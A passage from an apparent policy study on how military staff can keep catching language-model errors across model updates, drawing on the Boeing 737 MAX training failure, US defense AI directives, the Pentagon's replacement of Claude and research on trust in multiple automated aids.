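| Only the new weak spots, if she knows them perfectly | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Checking everything takes 900 more checks than checking only the old weak spots and catches 36 more errors, or one more error for every 25 extra checks. At two minutes a check, that is 50 minutes of work per error, so checking everything is worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than 50 minutes of her time. If she recognizes only 70% of the errors she looks at, the threshold rises to about 71 minutes.

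Checking the random tenth adds 90 checks and catches about four of the 36 errors, which is also 25 checks per error. Its advantage is a roughly 98% chance of catching at least one. The old model made no errors in those cases, so she can infer from a single error that the tool has changed and that she should check more widely until she knows the new pattern.

A real model would already have made some errors there. Suppose the old version got 1% of those cases wrong and the new one gets 4% wrong. If she treats three or more errors in 90 checks as a sign of change, she will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and notice the change about 70% of the time.

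Random checks are also slow to reveal new errors. At 20 answers a day, she would check about two of the supposedly safe ones daily and find the first new error after about 14 working days, having missed around nine others. If she knows the date of the update, she can check every answer for the first week. That takes the same 90 checks, but she would typically find the first error on the second day. A small random sample is still useful for the rest of the year, because developers may change a tool without telling its users.

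Knowing even some of the new weak spots would save a lot of work. If the first errors suggest that half of the 36 are in 90 summaries about units with similar names, finding an error in those summaries would take an average of five checks instead of 25.

### Matching the training to the work

A missed error in routine correspondence seldom wastes 50 minutes, so it is enough to know the tool's weak spots and check a small random sample. In fuel tables and orders, officers should check every critical figure, whichever model produced it, and use what they know of the model's weak spots only to decide what to check first when time is short.

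It is less clear which kind of training suits intelligence summaries. If checking one summary takes ten minutes of reading, checking 25 takes more than four hours, so checking everything is rarely worthwhile. Knowing the tool's weak spots would therefore save the most time here, but errors in prose are harder to describe in a simple rule. The best compromise is probably to teach users the habit of tracing only the claims a decision depends on to their sources, and to warn them about any error pattern the headquarters has confirmed.

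A staff college should spend most of its time on checking habits, because its students will use later versions of the model in their new posts. Units can teach weak spots in short notes that name the version they apply to. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such descriptions be simple and actionable and cover only common or serious failures. A note that meets this standard might read, "This version confuses units with similar names, so compare each unit's number with the original report." They also propose reissuing the descriptions after an update.

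The habits also need a definite trigger. An officer told to "verify all AI output" must decide for herself when she has done enough, and if she checks only when something seems odd, she will miss plausible errors. A rule to open the source of every fuel figure before an order leaves the headquarters is easier to follow and supervise, though none of these experiments tested such a rule.

### An error that no affordable check would reveal

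Suppose the model condenses 300 patrol reports to one line each. One patrol met no enemy but saw fresh digging beside a road, a possible sign of mines, and the model's line includes only the lack of enemy contact. Because that line is true and the summary leaves out any mention of mines, an officer in the habit of tracing claims to their sources has no reason to open the report. Knowing the model's weak spots would help only if someone had already noticed that this version drops such details, and even then she wouldn't know which of the 300 lines to doubt.

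Comparing every line with its report would take ten hours, but she has only one. In that hour she could compare 30 lines, with a one-in-ten chance of including the right one. Abandoning the model wouldn't help, because she could read only about 30 reports in that time. Searching the originals for "mine" or "digging" would take seconds, but it would work only if she thought of mines and the patrol had used those words.

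Neither kind of training would enable her to catch this error, but either could teach her not to assume the road is clear because the summary doesn't mention mines. She could divide the reports among ten colleagues. If they are busy, she can tell the commander that nobody has read the original reports for signs of mines, and ask for engineers to inspect the road before the convoy uses it.

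## Aircraft differences training and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines face the planning officer's problem whenever a manufacturer changes an aircraft that their pilots already know. Most of what the pilots have learned still applies, but some of it may now be wrong, and a full course on every new version would take too long. Airlines instead use differences training, which covers only what changed between two variants. This training depends on somebody knowing what changed and telling the pilots. Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not learn about one important change, and that change played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

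### Who decides how much pilots must relearn

To command a large aircraft or a jet in the United States, a pilot needs a type rating, a permanent endorsement for that type of aircraft. For each new variant, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether the existing rating covers it and how much extra training pilots need. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes the current process. The manufacturer compares the new variant with an aircraft that pilots already fly, lists the differences and proposes one of five training levels for each. The highest level on the list becomes the minimum training level for the variant.

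| Level | Least demanding training allowed | Check afterwards | Example in the FAA's sample tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a new manual page | None at the time | The walk-around inspection now includes a tailskid |
| B | A lecture, video or computer-based lesson | A check on the system or task | An optional autopilot alert |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | A check on such a device | Optional use of automatic throttles at takeoff |
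| D | Practice on a device that reproduces maneuvers in real time | A partial proficiency check | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | A full flight simulator | A full proficiency check | None |

Only Level E can lead to a separate type rating. Level A is for differences that are obvious in the cockpit, or so minor that it does no harm if pilots never read the bulletin about them or forget it.

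The manufacturer proposes a training level, but a board of FAA staff decides, largely by watching pilots. The board chooses pilots who know the old aircraft and have had no training on the new one. They fly a check in the old aircraft to set a baseline, then fly the new one. If they cope with all the differences, Level A or B is enough. If they can't handle the new aircraft safely, pilots need Level E training. For cases in between, the board gives pilots the proposed training, checks them again and watches them fly realistic routes, because a short check covers only part of what a pilot has to do. The board can skip the flights and rely on analysis if a change clearly doesn't affect handling.

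Under US regulations, pilots must take the whole initial course again, except for any parts the FAA finds unnecessary. The board can also set a schedule for practicing emergency procedures that routine checks don't always include, so that pilots don't go for long periods without using them.

Differences between aircraft don't have to be large to require a high level of training. The FAA (2007) gave the example of the Boeing 767-400, which it placed at Level D relative to the 767-200 after looking at flight deck differences such as displays and switch positions.

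### How the MAX's new software grew

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that was first approved in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous generation and sit in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. According to AirlineRatings, MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high.

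MCAS was an attempt at backward compatibility. It hid a difference in the aircraft so that pilots could keep their flying habits, but if it failed, it would do something that no earlier 737 had done.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how MCAS changed. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and its engineers didn't regard it as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The team's chair wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system." Boeing still considered high speed the critical case, so it did not update the system's safety assessment.

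MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing employee authorized to act on the FAA's behalf asked in 2015 whether this made MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design. The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on most of the aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering them after it found out.

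### How MCAS disappeared from the manual

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify on the MAX with Level B training, which can be done on a computer. Simulator sessions cost money and take pilots away from flights, so avoiding them made the aircraft more attractive to airlines that already flew 737s. Boeing was also under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing managers rejected a proposed backup airspeed indicator in 2013 because of its cost and because it might have required simulator training.

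In the same year, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact."

FAA staff were concerned that many small changes might together require more than Level B training, even if none did so alone. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering the combined effect and that the FAA's guidance didn't require it. The FAA accepted that answer in January 2016.

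In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual that tells crews how the aircraft's systems work, and the FAA agreed. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the more powerful version until after the first crash.

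The board that set the training level didn't fully understand the aircraft and had no way of knowing that information was missing. It accepted Level B, so software that could move the tail without a pilot's command went into service with less training than the Level D required for a 767 with new displays and switches.

Better information might not have been enough. The review team found that the test flights did not evaluate how crews performed, and that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's were typical of the pilots who would fly the aircraft. Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some pilots moved to it without having flown the previous model.

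### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported from the Indonesian investigation that a Florida repair company had miscalibrated the sensor. On the next flight, its false readings triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to stabilize the aircraft. A third pilot, traveling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

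The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

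Boeing had counted on pilots to deal with such a failure. Federal regulators assumed in their guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic." The company also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because it expected crews to return the stabilizer to its proper position each time.

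Real crews also faced several warnings at once, set off by the same bad sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not adequately considered how these warnings might distract pilots from what the stabilizer was doing. Real crews may therefore have needed longer than the test pilot's ten seconds.

Three of the four pilots in the two crashes had thousands of hours on the 737, so inexperience with the aircraft doesn't explain the crashes well. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for over 5,100 hours and his first officer for over 4,200. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, but only 103 of them, or about 2%, were on the MAX. His first officer had 207 hours on 737s. Through long practice on earlier versions, the three experienced pilots had built habits that suited those versions.

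### What had changed for the pilots

On earlier 737s, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could produce false warnings, but there was no MCAS to put the aircraft into a dive in response to the sensor's reading. Pilots learned separately to cut power to a stabilizer that moved by itself. On the MAX, one faulty sensor could trigger false warnings and move the stabilizer at the same time, and the stabilizer could start moving again after the pilots had corrected it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that, under certain conditions, MCAS invalidated the old assumptions about how crews would respond to a faulty sensor.

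The pilots' learned responses were valid for the earlier aircraft, and nobody had told them what had changed. Cutting power to the stabilizer motor was one of those responses, and it still worked, saving the flight from Denpasar. But pilots first had to recognize that they had a stabilizer problem, and familiar sensor warnings now pointed to something more dangerous. An officer has a similar problem when a trust cue stays the same after an update but its meaning changes.

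This account fits the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that gave crews a procedure for an uncontrolled stabilizer. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later, so the written instructions had evidently not removed the danger. The review team noted that MAX training included exercises with an uncontrolled stabilizer but did not specifically teach pilots how speed affects the force they need to move it by hand.

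An older case suggests that even a very simple new written procedure can fail. After Helios Airways flight 522, a 737, crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later riding with a crew from a major US airline when the horn went off, and the pilots did not put on their masks. In 2008, the FAA added a requirement to brief the procedure before the first flight of each day.

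### Why training was not the main fault

The MAX was not mainly a training failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS did not check its sensor's readings against another source or limit its own authority enough to contain a failure. Boeing went against its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots as the main protection before it had tried to remove the hazard or add a warning. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have made the design safer. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), a summary of the final Indonesian report, describes Boeing as the catalyst of the accident but not its only cause, since the investigators listed nine contributing factors. These included design, maintenance and training, according to *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019).

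Design mattered at least as much as training because a better design would have protected every crew, whatever they knew. If MCAS had required both sensors to agree, one bad sensor could not have triggered it. Even with excellent training, pilots would have had only a few seconds to find the right response among several alarms. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a jet on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that manufacturers should first design aircraft without "inadvertent traps."

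The fixes addressed both design and training. The first two safety issues in a review by the FAA (2021) concerned the design of MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could reset and activate again. In September 2020, aviation authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met in London to review Boeing's training proposals, Good Morning America reported. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again that November, after 20 months on the ground, it required revised software and simulator training for pilots, and no longer considered a computer lesson enough.

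### How far the comparison with language models goes

The comparison with model updates is weakest on the list of changes, which is the main strength of differences training. Boeing's engineers chose to add MCAS and could have explained it to pilots in a paragraph. A language-model developer can describe a new feature in the same way, but most changes in a model's answers are side effects of training that nobody chose individually. They include negative flips, which may be scattered among thousands of better answers. After the crashes, members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers give the FAA a full list of proposed changes, "no matter how trivial," but no developer could write such a list for a new model's behavior.

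An aircraft's approved design also stays fixed until someone approves a change, so lessons about it remain accurate until then. A model that runs on a developer's servers can change after an officer's training, which may make the course notes outdated. A downloaded model is easier to keep unchanged, although the software around it may still change.

Finally, pilots can train for a known failure with a known remedy, such as using a pair of switches. An officer has no equally direct way to remove a false sentence from an intelligence summary. The closest equivalent is a habit of checking, which takes longer and sometimes misses the error. Both MAX crews could tell within moments that something was wrong, but the officer may not know that she needs to check, because a fluent wrong answer comes with no warning.

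On the other hand, AI models are much easier to test than aircraft. A headquarters can run a new version on 1,000 old staff products overnight, and nobody is hurt if it fails. Officers also usually have minutes or hours to respond to an error, so a few seconds' delay in recognizing it matters less than it would for a pilot.

### Testing the people as well as the model

The part of the aviation system that carries over best is a test that doesn't require a list of changes. The FAA's board tests pilots who know the old aircraft on the new one, without training, and sees what they get wrong. An armed force could do the same with officers who have learned to use the old version of a model.

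Suppose ten such officers each judge 20 wrong answers from the old version and 20 from the new one, mixed with many right answers so that officers who distrust everything don't appear skilled. If they catch 70% of the old version's errors and nearly as many of the new version's, a short notice may be enough. If they catch only 50% of the new version's errors, they need practice with the new kinds of error. If they do no better on the new version than untrained colleagues, they may need most of the course again.

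With 200 judgments per version, this test would almost always detect a drop from 70% to 50%, but it would detect a drop to 60% only a little over half the time. These figures assume that one officer's 20 judgments are unrelated to each other, so they are optimistic. The test also needs enough real errors. Finding 20 errors would require checking about 400 answers if the new version gets one in 20 wrong, and about 4,000 if it gets one in 200 wrong. The result applies only to the kinds of work in the test, so a change elsewhere could still go unnoticed.

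Someone without a stake in the answer should run the test. Boeing had commercial reasons to want Level B, and a command that has promised its staff a new model may likewise prefer an email to a week of practice. A military evaluator would also need enough staff to do its own tests instead of accepting the developer's results. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, while about 1,500 worked in the part of the company that handled approvals on the FAA's behalf.

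FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reported that, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in its evaluations of large airliners. For a staff tool, the equivalent is to test it with ordinary officers as well as the enthusiasts who volunteered for the trial.

AI developers can't tell users about changes they haven't found, but they should still disclose those they have. Boeing knew about MCAS and could have told pilots. The FAA now asks manufacturers for their data on design features that might affect pilots, including any data on features they concluded had no effect. A model developer could report the test categories in which a new version did worse or stayed the same, as well as those in which it improved. It could also list the kinds of work it didn't test.

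Officers would then know that the version had changed, what the developer had found and what nobody had tested. Sending this information would still be only Level A training. Under the FAA's standard, a notice about a change that users can't see for themselves is enough only if failing to read it would do no harm. A notice may therefore be enough for a new writing style, but not for a new tendency to mix up enemy units.

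## Model release schedules and military training cycles

The amount of training worth giving on a model update depends partly on how soon the next update will arrive. Developers choose the release dates, and an officer's language model may change several times before her next course.

### How many releases fit between two courses

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the US defense department's digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). His memorandum makes meeting this deadline a primary criterion for buying models and rejects working with models that are "months or years old".

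Some developers release new versions quickly. Google released versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 of Gemini Flash within about three and a half months of 2026, or about one every five weeks. The table shows how many new versions would appear between training sessions at that pace.

| Time between sessions | New versions |
|---|---|
| Six weeks, the refresher interval that would keep three quarters of an accuracy gain | About 1 |
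| Six months, as for reservists who train twice a year | About 5 |
| One year | About 10 |
| Two years after a course that nobody repeats | About 21 |

The last row is the most realistic for the AI courses described so far. The Marine Corps requires its 45-minute course only once, and the Army staff college's students take their 48-hour elective shortly before they leave. Also, if course writers need three months to draft a lesson on one version's errors and get it approved, two or three newer versions will be out before the first class.

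Gemini Flash may be an extreme case, and the department does not have to install every version. But even a model that changed twice a year would change four times in two years.

The memorandum requires monthly reports on how quickly the department's leading AI projects deploy their tools. It also requires measures of how much people use AI and how it affects missions, and says future funding will depend mainly on these measures. It asks for plans to hire and develop AI talent but sets no schedule for retraining users after an update. None of the measures it names specifically tracks whether users catch errors, and an officer who accepts every answer unchecked could raise the usage figures more than a careful colleague.

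### When a newer model makes up for lost familiarity

The official argument for speed is that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a new version would correct an error in a fuel table, each week of delay leaves the planning officer exposed to that error. The ability to update quickly is also a safety measure, because updates can repair dangerous faults. US policy requires the makers of some autonomous weapons to show that they can reprogram the weapons fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

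But the latest version isn't always better at a particular job. The table shows how often each Gemini Flash version's grades matched a human's on the two test sets Yu and colleagues used for relevance grading.

| Version | Simple prompt | Prompt with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 47.6%, 53.3% | 52.2%, 54.1% |
| 3.6 | 48.3%, 53.6% | 49.8%, 59.8% |
| 3.7 | 45.0%, 51.6% | 52.6%, 62.6% |
| 3.8 | 46.7%, 51.2% | 52.3%, 61.3% |

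A headquarters using the simple prompt would have done slightly better by staying on version 3.5 than by installing all three updates. With the rubric, updating would have gained seven points on one test set and almost nothing on the other. But grading passages is a narrow task, and the same updates may have brought large gains in planning or programming.

Whether frequent updates are worthwhile also depends on how quickly people learn a new version's weak spots. Suppose the officer catches 40% of a version's errors at first and 70% once she knows where it fails. A new version is released every five weeks. One headquarters installs every release, while another installs every fifth release and so keeps each version for 25 weeks. Both start with the same new version. The last column shows how much each release would have to reduce the model's errors for the two headquarters to miss the same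 number of errors over 25 weeks.

| Weeks needed to learn a version | Errors missed, updating every 5 weeks | Errors missed, updating every 25 weeks | Reduction in errors needed per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 13% |
| 4 | 54% | 35% | 22% |

If releases come every five weeks and learning takes four, an officer who gets every release knows the model's weak spots for only one week in five. Each release must then reduce errors by more than a fifth to make up for her lost familiarity. If she needs only a week to learn, a reduction of 7% is enough. Officers seldom get feedback on the model's answers, so learning may take longer than four weeks. An officer who needs more than five would still be learning when the next release arrived.

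These figures are invented, and they rest on the assumption that knowing the old version doesn't help with the new one. Frequent updates look better if some of that knowledge carries over, or if the officer has checking habits that work with any version, because she then loses less with each change. The calculation also counts all errors as equally harmful, though a headquarters might accept more errors in correspondence to avoid one in an order.

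### What US policy requires when a model changes

On June 5, five months after Hegseth's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) added pressure for speed. It gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or "materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on without federal knowledge and approval.

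The approval rule mainly protects the government from suppliers that might withdraw or weaken a tool, but it could also help with training, because an official who has to approve a change in advance can warn users that it is coming. But NSPM-11 doesn't define a material change or require anyone to tell users about one. An official might approve an update because it is secure and more accurate on average, without checking whether it gets wrong some questions that the old version got right.

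NSPM-11 also orders a national security AI curriculum, due by October 3. It must ensure that relevant staff are trained to use AI systems according to official guidance and "maintain literacy on the current AI frontier", including its limitations. Staff could hardly maintain this literacy through a single course, but the memorandum sets no interval for repeating the training and doesn't mention retraining after a model changes. As of early December 2026, no curriculum appears to be public, though agencies may have an unpublished one.

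The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already sets rules for retesting weapons after a change. Once a weapon covered by the directive has passed its initial operational tests, later changes need appropriate testing to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. A new way of operating needs tests tailored to it, while a change in how the system moves between operating states may require testing the whole system again. Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval, and they need it again if their algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

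The directive is less specific about operator training. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and must periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and can't do. The directive doesn't specify how often these reviews must happen, and it doesn't explicitly require retraining after a software change. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover a language model that drafts movement tables or summarizes reports.

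NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by September 3 and annual reviews after that. In a June letter objecting to the deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops, and warned that adversaries might deliberately cause incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

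A revised directive could bring some staff software under the retesting rules. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that software count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's article notes that it is unclear how the current definitions would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. Even a broad definition would probably leave out most of the planning officer's work, such as fuel tables, although a wrong fuel table can also put soldiers in danger.

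### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

In 2026, the US defense department had to replace Claude, a language model that many of its staff knew well. In late 2024, Claude's maker, Anthropic, had become the first AI company cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the department used Claude as a chatbot on top of existing software, mainly to summarize large amounts of information, and the model could not launch weapons.

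Anthropic wanted to limit the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department refused. On February 27, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that he expected Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months during the transition. The company received the formal letter on March 4. MeriTalk gave the limit as 180 days, which would have ended on August 31 if counted from the letter.

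Estimates of how hard it would be to replace Claude varied widely. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Department users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) said it could take 18 months. MeriTalk reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, expected minimal disruption. He said the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and was adding others, and that "the workflows are very similar".

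These estimates are compatible because they concern different parts of the change. Installing a model may take minutes, while the 18 months were for rebuilding the software connected to Claude and recertifying it. Similar workflows mean officers can keep typing the same kinds of requests. None of the three estimates covers how long officers would need to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

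Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, raised that problem. She told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" early in the transition, when people would be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The magazine considered the most experienced users especially exposed, because they had customized their workflows the most and knew Claude's faults best. These are predictions, but they match the assembly-line experiment, in which an incompatible update hurt players who had learned the old assistant's weak spots.

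Michael's forecast also has some support. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which the same grading prompt worked about equally well with models from two different developers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, though less well with Llama 3.3 and smaller models. Staff who moved between two strong models might therefore have seen little change in the average quality of their summaries. But two models with the same average can make different errors, and an officer following a familiar workflow has no reason to look for them.

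The timing made the change riskier. Capacity, citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the conflict with Iran, and sources said the tool was still in use after the blacklisting. Staff may therefore have had to learn a new model's errors when the consequences of missing one were unusually serious. But the six-month transition gave them more time than an ordinary update would, at least where both models were available. The Marine Corps moved faster in one case. On March 20, a Marine colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, a battlefield data platform.

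As of September 11, the department expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If it kept to that schedule, it would finish about a month after the deadline but far sooner than 18 months, so officials would have estimated the length of the move itself more accurately than users did. The move would still have taken about seven months, long enough for six new versions of a model that changes every five weeks. Some staff may have had to learn their replacement tool's errors more than once before the move was complete.

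The ban was still in force in late October. A federal appeals court had upheld it in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 21, Vincent reported that a bipartisan group of former US officials had asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". If the court reversed its ruling and the department brought Claude back, experienced users would return knowing versions that might be a year old or more.

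### Using the 30 days before installation

The 30-day target gives the department some time to prepare, because the 30 days begin when the developer releases a model to the public. A headquarters could spend the first week running the new version on old staff products with known answers. In the second week, officers who know the old version could judge the new version's answers without any training on it. That would leave two weeks to write and deliver a briefing.

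This schedule would be hard to protect under the January memorandum, which lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers" and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. A commander who wanted to test how well people worked with a new version might have to argue for every day of delay. The schedule would be easier to protect if the department counted the test as part of deployment, so that a model met the 30-day target only once its users had been briefed.

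### Keeping one version for critical work

A headquarters could keep the same model version for fuel tables and orders for six months and use newer ones for correspondence. If new versions came out at the pace of Gemini Flash, it would skip about four releases out of five for fuel tables and orders. Officers would have time to learn the version's weaknesses, and trainers could write a lesson that stayed accurate for most of that period.

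A fixed version also keeps its faults, so the headquarters would need an exception for urgent repairs. It would also need an exemption from the 30-day target. The developer would have to agree to keep the old version running, which the department could require in its contracts. The January memorandum already requires AI systems to be built from parts that other companies can replace. The same design could let a headquarters keep its model while updating the surrounding software, though a new search component could still change the answers.

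The military can also use a fixed version only while its relationship with the supplier lasts. Keeping one version of Claude for critical work would not have protected officers once the department decided to remove the whole product. NSPM-11's preference for several vendors reduces that risk but gives staff more tools to learn.

### Matching the briefing to the change

A notice listing what an update made worse takes little time to read, but with ten updates a year, people would soon stop reading notices that seldom affect them. A short briefing with a few examples of new errors would give them some practice, but it would take far more time. GenAI.mil is meant to serve three million people, so a 15-minute briefing for all of them would take 750,000 working hours. If an update affected the work of only one in 20, briefing just those people would take 37,500 hours.

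The rules for weapons already require more testing for larger changes, and a headquarters could scale training in the same way. The table shows one way to do this, based on results from the test in which officers who know the old version judge the new version's answers.

| Result of the test | Response |
|---|---|
| Officers catch about as many errors as before | A notice |
| They miss a new kind of error in one product | A 15-minute briefing for people who make or check that product |
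| They catch clearly fewer errors in several products | A two-hour practice session before they use the new version for orders |
| They do no better than untrained colleagues | A new course on the tool's weak spots, with the old version kept for critical work until it ends |

If six of ten updates in a year needed only a notice, three needed a briefing and one needed a practice session, an officer affected by all of them would spend two and three quarter hours in training, plus the time to read the notices. Even a busy staff could fit that in, whereas repeating a 48-hour course after each update would take 480 hours. No armed force is known to have tried grading its training in this way, and the thresholds would need adjusting once there was evidence on how many errors people missed after each kind of update.

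A change of supplier should start at the bottom of the table unless tests show that officers need less. While both models are available, officers can give them the same reports and see where the new one gets something wrong that the old one got right. A headquarters that might lose a tool at short notice could save a few hundred of its answers now, along with the source documents and a record of which answers were wrong, so that officers can still make this comparison later.

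## Using several AI tools side by side

The planning officer may find several language models at her new headquarters instead of one. She then has to remember where each tends to go wrong, but she can also ask two of them the same question and compare the answers.

### The tools on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only tool. By the start of July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On August 31 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok. It had also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic prevented that (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department does not appear to have added any other company's model by early December. In one week of September, the portal had more than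 two million users (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), out of a workforce of about three million.

The department has cleared all three tools for sensitive but unclassified information. An officer who also summarizes classified reports needs another tool on another network. In May the department made deals with several companies to supply models there, but Obis (2026) wrote in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* that it was unclear when the models would be available.

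Lopez's official article, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, says staff can take free live or on-demand training for each platform and presents the new line-up as a chance to get a "first, second and third opinion". Advice on which tool to use for each job seems to be informal. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an unnamed defense official recommended Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work". This may be a good tip, but it doesn't cover the errors each tool makes, which an officer needs to know about to check its output.

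### One level of trust or several

An officer with tool-specific trust judges each tool by its own record, so a mistake by Grok doesn't change how much she trusts Gemini. An officer with system-wide trust trusts all the tools equally, so a mistake by any one lowers her trust in all of them.

Experiments with simulated aircraft instruments suggest that people lean toward system-wide trust. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Participants combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability rather than judging each aid separately.

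Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that the aids in this line of research were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Someone who averaged a perfect aid and a 75% one would expect both to be right 87.5% of the time, and so would trust the perfect aid 12.5 percentage points too little and the faulty one 12.5 points too much.

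With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system, so it understandably affected how people judged the whole. In later experiments it was a smaller share. One had four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. Another had eight, with seven aids that were always right and one that was right 70% of the time, for an average accuracy of 96%. The faulty aid still lowered reliance on the accurate ones. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms reduced that reliance more than missed faults did.

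In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but their rates of agreement with each aid still largely reflected system-wide trust.

Distrust can also spread to devices that people have never seen in action. Rice, Winter and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people also reported less trust in other devices on the plane, from the autopilot to the video screens. A second survey, of 120 people, found the same pattern with a rental car whose low-fuel light was faulty. Age, income and familiarity with automation didn't predict who would lose trust in the other devices. How bad people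 said they felt when automation fails did predict it, but explained only about a fifth of the differences between them.

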